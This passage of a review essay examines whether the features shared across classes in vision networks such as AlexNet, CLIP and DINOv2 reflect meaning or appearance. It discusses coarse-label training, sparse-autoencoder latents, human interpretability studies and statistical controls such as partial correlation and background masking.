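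In *Categories vs Semantic Features*, Suresh, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the features that classes share depend on what a network learns to predict from photographs, or on the photographs alone. They used two copies of the AlexNet classifier and 330,000 photographs of 86 categories. One network learned to name the category, while the other learned to produce all of the category's semantic features, taken from lists that people had written. An earlier abstract of this work, *Can deep convolutional networks explain the semantic structure that humans see*, reports about 2,000 features and lists the categories as 46 kinds of animal and 40 kinds of artefact, such as tools and vehicles.

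The two networks learned very different similarities between images at every stage of processing. The feature-producing network's similarities were closer to human similarity judgements and better predicted people's choices when they compared three items.

The training targets probably explain much of this. Feature lists contain information about how categories relate, which category labels lack. If lizards and tortoises share 300 features while lizards and trumpets share 20 (invented figures), the first pair's targets are already more alike. The result therefore shows that a network can learn human-like similarity from photographs when the targets contain it, and that a network trained on names misses some of it. It doesn't show that the shared features in ordinary classifiers are semantic, and if anything it suggests that many are not. Feature lists like these also usually include visible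 properties, such as having four legs.

Broader labels can also help. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (2018) reports that networks trained on everyday labels such as "dog" matched human similarity ratings much better than networks trained on narrower labels such as breeds. But it also notes that an earlier network trained only on narrow labels did about as well as those trained on everyday labels, so the benefit may depend on the network.

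Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, went much further and trained networks on as few as two classes. They made the labels as follows:

1. Run all the ImageNet photographs through an existing network, such as CLIP, and find the direction along which its outputs vary most.
2. Split the photographs into two equal halves along that direction.
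3. Split them again along the direction with the next most variation, and so on. Three splits give eight classes, each with about 94,000 to 221,000 photographs when the labels come from CLIP.
4. Train a new network from scratch to predict the class of each photograph.

A simple network trained on eight such classes matched human similarities on THINGS better than the same network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It also did better than every existing network in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3 (a successor to DINOv2). Broad labels also beat the 1,000 classes in three more modern architectures. Even a network trained with broad labels on only 10,000 photographs did better than one that had learned the 1,000 classes from about a million.

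CLIP-based labels could pass on some of what CLIP learned from captions, so Mehta and Bonner also made eight classes by hand. They sorted the ImageNet classes by whether the thing is natural or artificial, small enough to hold or larger, and found indoors or outdoors. The resulting network again beat the one trained on 1,000 classes on THINGS, though it did slightly worse than the one trained on CLIP-based labels. Labels based on raw pixels, which mostly reflect colour and layout, produced networks that matched brain responses less well than an untrained network did. So broad labels also have to group images by something closer to meaning, although "indoors or outdoors" is a distinction between scenes.

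It is less clear how much the networks learned beyond broad divisions. In the invented example with three animals and three artefacts, a network that only distinguished the two groups had a correlation of 0.85 with human ratings. Training on eight broad classes encourages a network to separate groups in this way. Mehta and Bonner report that the eight-class network did better for 82% of objects and in all ten categories they examined. But each object's score is based on its similarity to all the other objects, so the score for a gorilla can rise just because the network separates animals from vehicles and food. Correlations among animals alone would be more informative. The study also compared whole activations, so it doesn't show whether broad labels lead related classes to share more latents.

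### Latents that fire on things that look different

A latent is more likely to represent meaning if it fires on images that have a subject in common but look different. Stevens and colleagues found one in a 24,576-latent SAE trained on CLIP. It fires on photographs of car accidents and crashed planes, on cartoons of crashes and on damaged metal in general. The closest latent they found for DINOv2 didn't fire reliably on the same examples, and the ImageNet images that activated it most didn't fit the idea of a crash.

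They also found a CLIP latent for Brazil. It responds to views of Rio de Janeiro, the national flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 latent also responds to Brazilian images, but the ImageNet images that activate it most are of lamps.

Stevens and colleagues attribute the difference to CLIP's captions, which is plausible because photographs and cartoons of the same thing are captioned with the same words. It would also fit the earlier finding that the dimensions of VGG16, which was trained without captions, were more often visual than people's. But captions can also link different kinds of things. Few people would call a flag and a pavement similar because both are Brazilian, and the "pool" latent described earlier covers both swimming pools and billiard tables. So a latent that doesn't depend on appearance can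 still add to the overlap between classes that people judge dissimilar.

This evidence comes from a few latents that the researchers chose and inspected by eye, with one SAE per network. Since SAE dictionaries vary between training runs, another SAE for DINOv2 might have a latent for crashes. CLIP and DINOv2 also learned from different images, so captions may not be the only cause of the difference between them. Researchers could test this better by choosing the subjects in advance, collecting photographs and drawings of each, and scoring every latent in several dictionaries.

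### Whether people understand the features

If a network's features represent what people see in images, people should be able to work out what those features are. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested this with latents from six vision transformers: two trained on labels, plus CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a latent, with heatmaps showing where, and a synthetic image made to activate it. Some then clicked where they expected the latent to activate in a new photograph, and others described it in words. The researchers scored the descriptions by how well they fitted the images according to CLIP (plausibility) and how similar they were across people (agreement). The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

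They then checked whether people understood the latents better in networks whose similarities were closer to human ones. The table gives the rank correlations across the six networks.

| Human data | Level of detail | Clicking | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | Coarse | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Levels | Coarse | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Levels | Class boundary | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
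| Levels | Fine | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| NIGHTS | Fine | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |

Only the THINGS results were statistically significant (p = 0.036 for clicking and about 0.03 for the other two). Colin and colleagues conclude that coarse-grained similarity, but not fine-grained similarity, is associated with understandable features.

The pattern is suggestive, but six networks are too few to establish it. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.84 is about 0.1 to 0.98, using a standard approximation. For the fine-grained Levels result of 0.20, the interval is −0.73 to 0.87, so fine-grained similarity could matter just as much. The ranking is also fragile. CLIP and DINOv3 had almost identical clicking scores (0.797 and 0.796), and they swapped places when the researchers kept only latents that recurred in a second SAE. Swapping two neighbours changes a rank correlation among six items by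 at least 0.06, and a drop of that size from 0.84 would raise the p-value to about 0.07.

Colin and colleagues also tested many other properties, including accuracy and how concentrated each latent's activity is within an image. In the paper and its appendices, they report 33 correlations between a property of the networks and a measure of understanding. If nothing were related, one or two of these would be significant by chance. Seven were, but the three THINGS results are nearly the same result, because the networks rank similarly on all three measures of understanding. None of them has a p-value below 0.0015, the threshold under a strict correction for 33 tests.

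Concentrated activity predicted clicking and plausibility better than coarse-grained similarity did, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.99. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two properties with so few networks. Understandable features also needn't be semantic. People can easily point to stripes or a patch of orange, but classes with nothing else in common could share a latent for either.

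The study gives a reason to be careful with latents that researchers have interpreted by eye, because participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's latents, even though DINOv2 came last on both clicking and agreement. People also understood CLIP's latents less well than those of a label-trained network of the same size, so training on captions doesn't seem to make latents easier to understand in general.

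### Controls that could settle a case

One control is to check whether overlap still predicts human similarity among pairs of classes that look equally alike. If r_OH is the correlation between overlap and human similarity, r_OV the correlation between overlap and visual similarity, and r_HV the correlation between human and visual similarity, the correlation with visual similarity held fixed is

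r = (r_OH − r_OV·r_HV) / √((1 − r_OV²)(1 − r_HV²))

For example, if feature overlap has a correlation of 0.5 with human similarity judgements and 0.7 with visual similarity, and the judgements have a correlation of 0.6 with visual similarity, then controlling for visual similarity reduces the correlation between overlap and the judgements from 0.5 to 0.14. Most of the original match would then be due to appearance. A regression can control for shared scenes and the network's error rates in the same way.

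Mukherjee and Rogers (2025), in *Using drawings and deep neural networks to characterize the building blocks*, used a similar approach with line drawings and five networks. When the drawings showed recognisable objects, people's similarity judgements mostly followed the objects' categories, and the networks' features added little predictive power. For abstract drawings, the features explained a significant part of the judgements that no other predictor in the analysis explained. An overlap study should also check what features add beyond object categories, because a network's match with people on familiar objects may come almost entirely from those categories.

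The result depends on how well visual similarity is measured. If the measure in the example had a reliability of only 0.5, its correlations with overlap and human similarity would fall to about 0.49 and 0.42, and the controlled correlation would rise from 0.14 to 0.37. The overlap would seem much more semantic only because the measure of appearance was worse. In *The contribution of features, shape, and semantics to object similarity*, Pitchford, Ólafsdóttir and colleagues (2024) had people separately rate overall shape (from silhouettes), internal features and relatedness in meaning. Ratings like these, averaged over many people, would be better than comparing pixels.

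The measure of human similarity judgements should also depend as little as possible on appearance. Researchers could ask people to compare the names of classes instead of photographs, or use lists of semantic features. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (2025) reports that lists extended using AI predicted 86% of people's choices about which of two words was closer to a third, compared with 60% for word vectors and 50% for guessing. Researchers who use such lists should leave out features that a photograph can show, such as "is round", and keep ones like "is edible".

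Background masking tests whether the overlap comes from shared scenes. A researcher would cut out the rock beauty, place it on other backgrounds and measure its overlap with the coral reef again. If the shared latents disappear, they came from the water and coral around the fish. The reverse test removes the fish and keeps the scene, much as Żukowska and colleagues did to find their class circuits. Varied backgrounds are better than plain grey, because grey might activate its own latents and raise the overlap between all masked classes.

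Another control is to remove the shared latents, as Lim and colleagues did with each class's top latents, and test whether the network gets worse at recognising both classes. The effects of suppressing a latent can be specific. When Stevens and colleagues suppressed one for blue feathers, the prediction for a blue jay changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. When they suppressed one for sand, the network relabelled the sand as earth or water, and its labels for the rest of the picture barely changed.

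If removing the shared latents harms recognition of both classes, the network uses those latents for both, but they could still represent either meaning or appearance. Testing a third class can help distinguish the two. If removing the latents that oranges and basketballs share also harms recognition of other round orange things but not of bananas, those latents probably represent appearance. If removing the latents that oranges and bananas share harms recognition of strawberries but not of basketballs or yellow taxis, that is much better evidence that they represent fruit. The researcher should compare each result with the effect of removing equally active latents that the classes don't share, because removing enough latents of any kind will harm every class.
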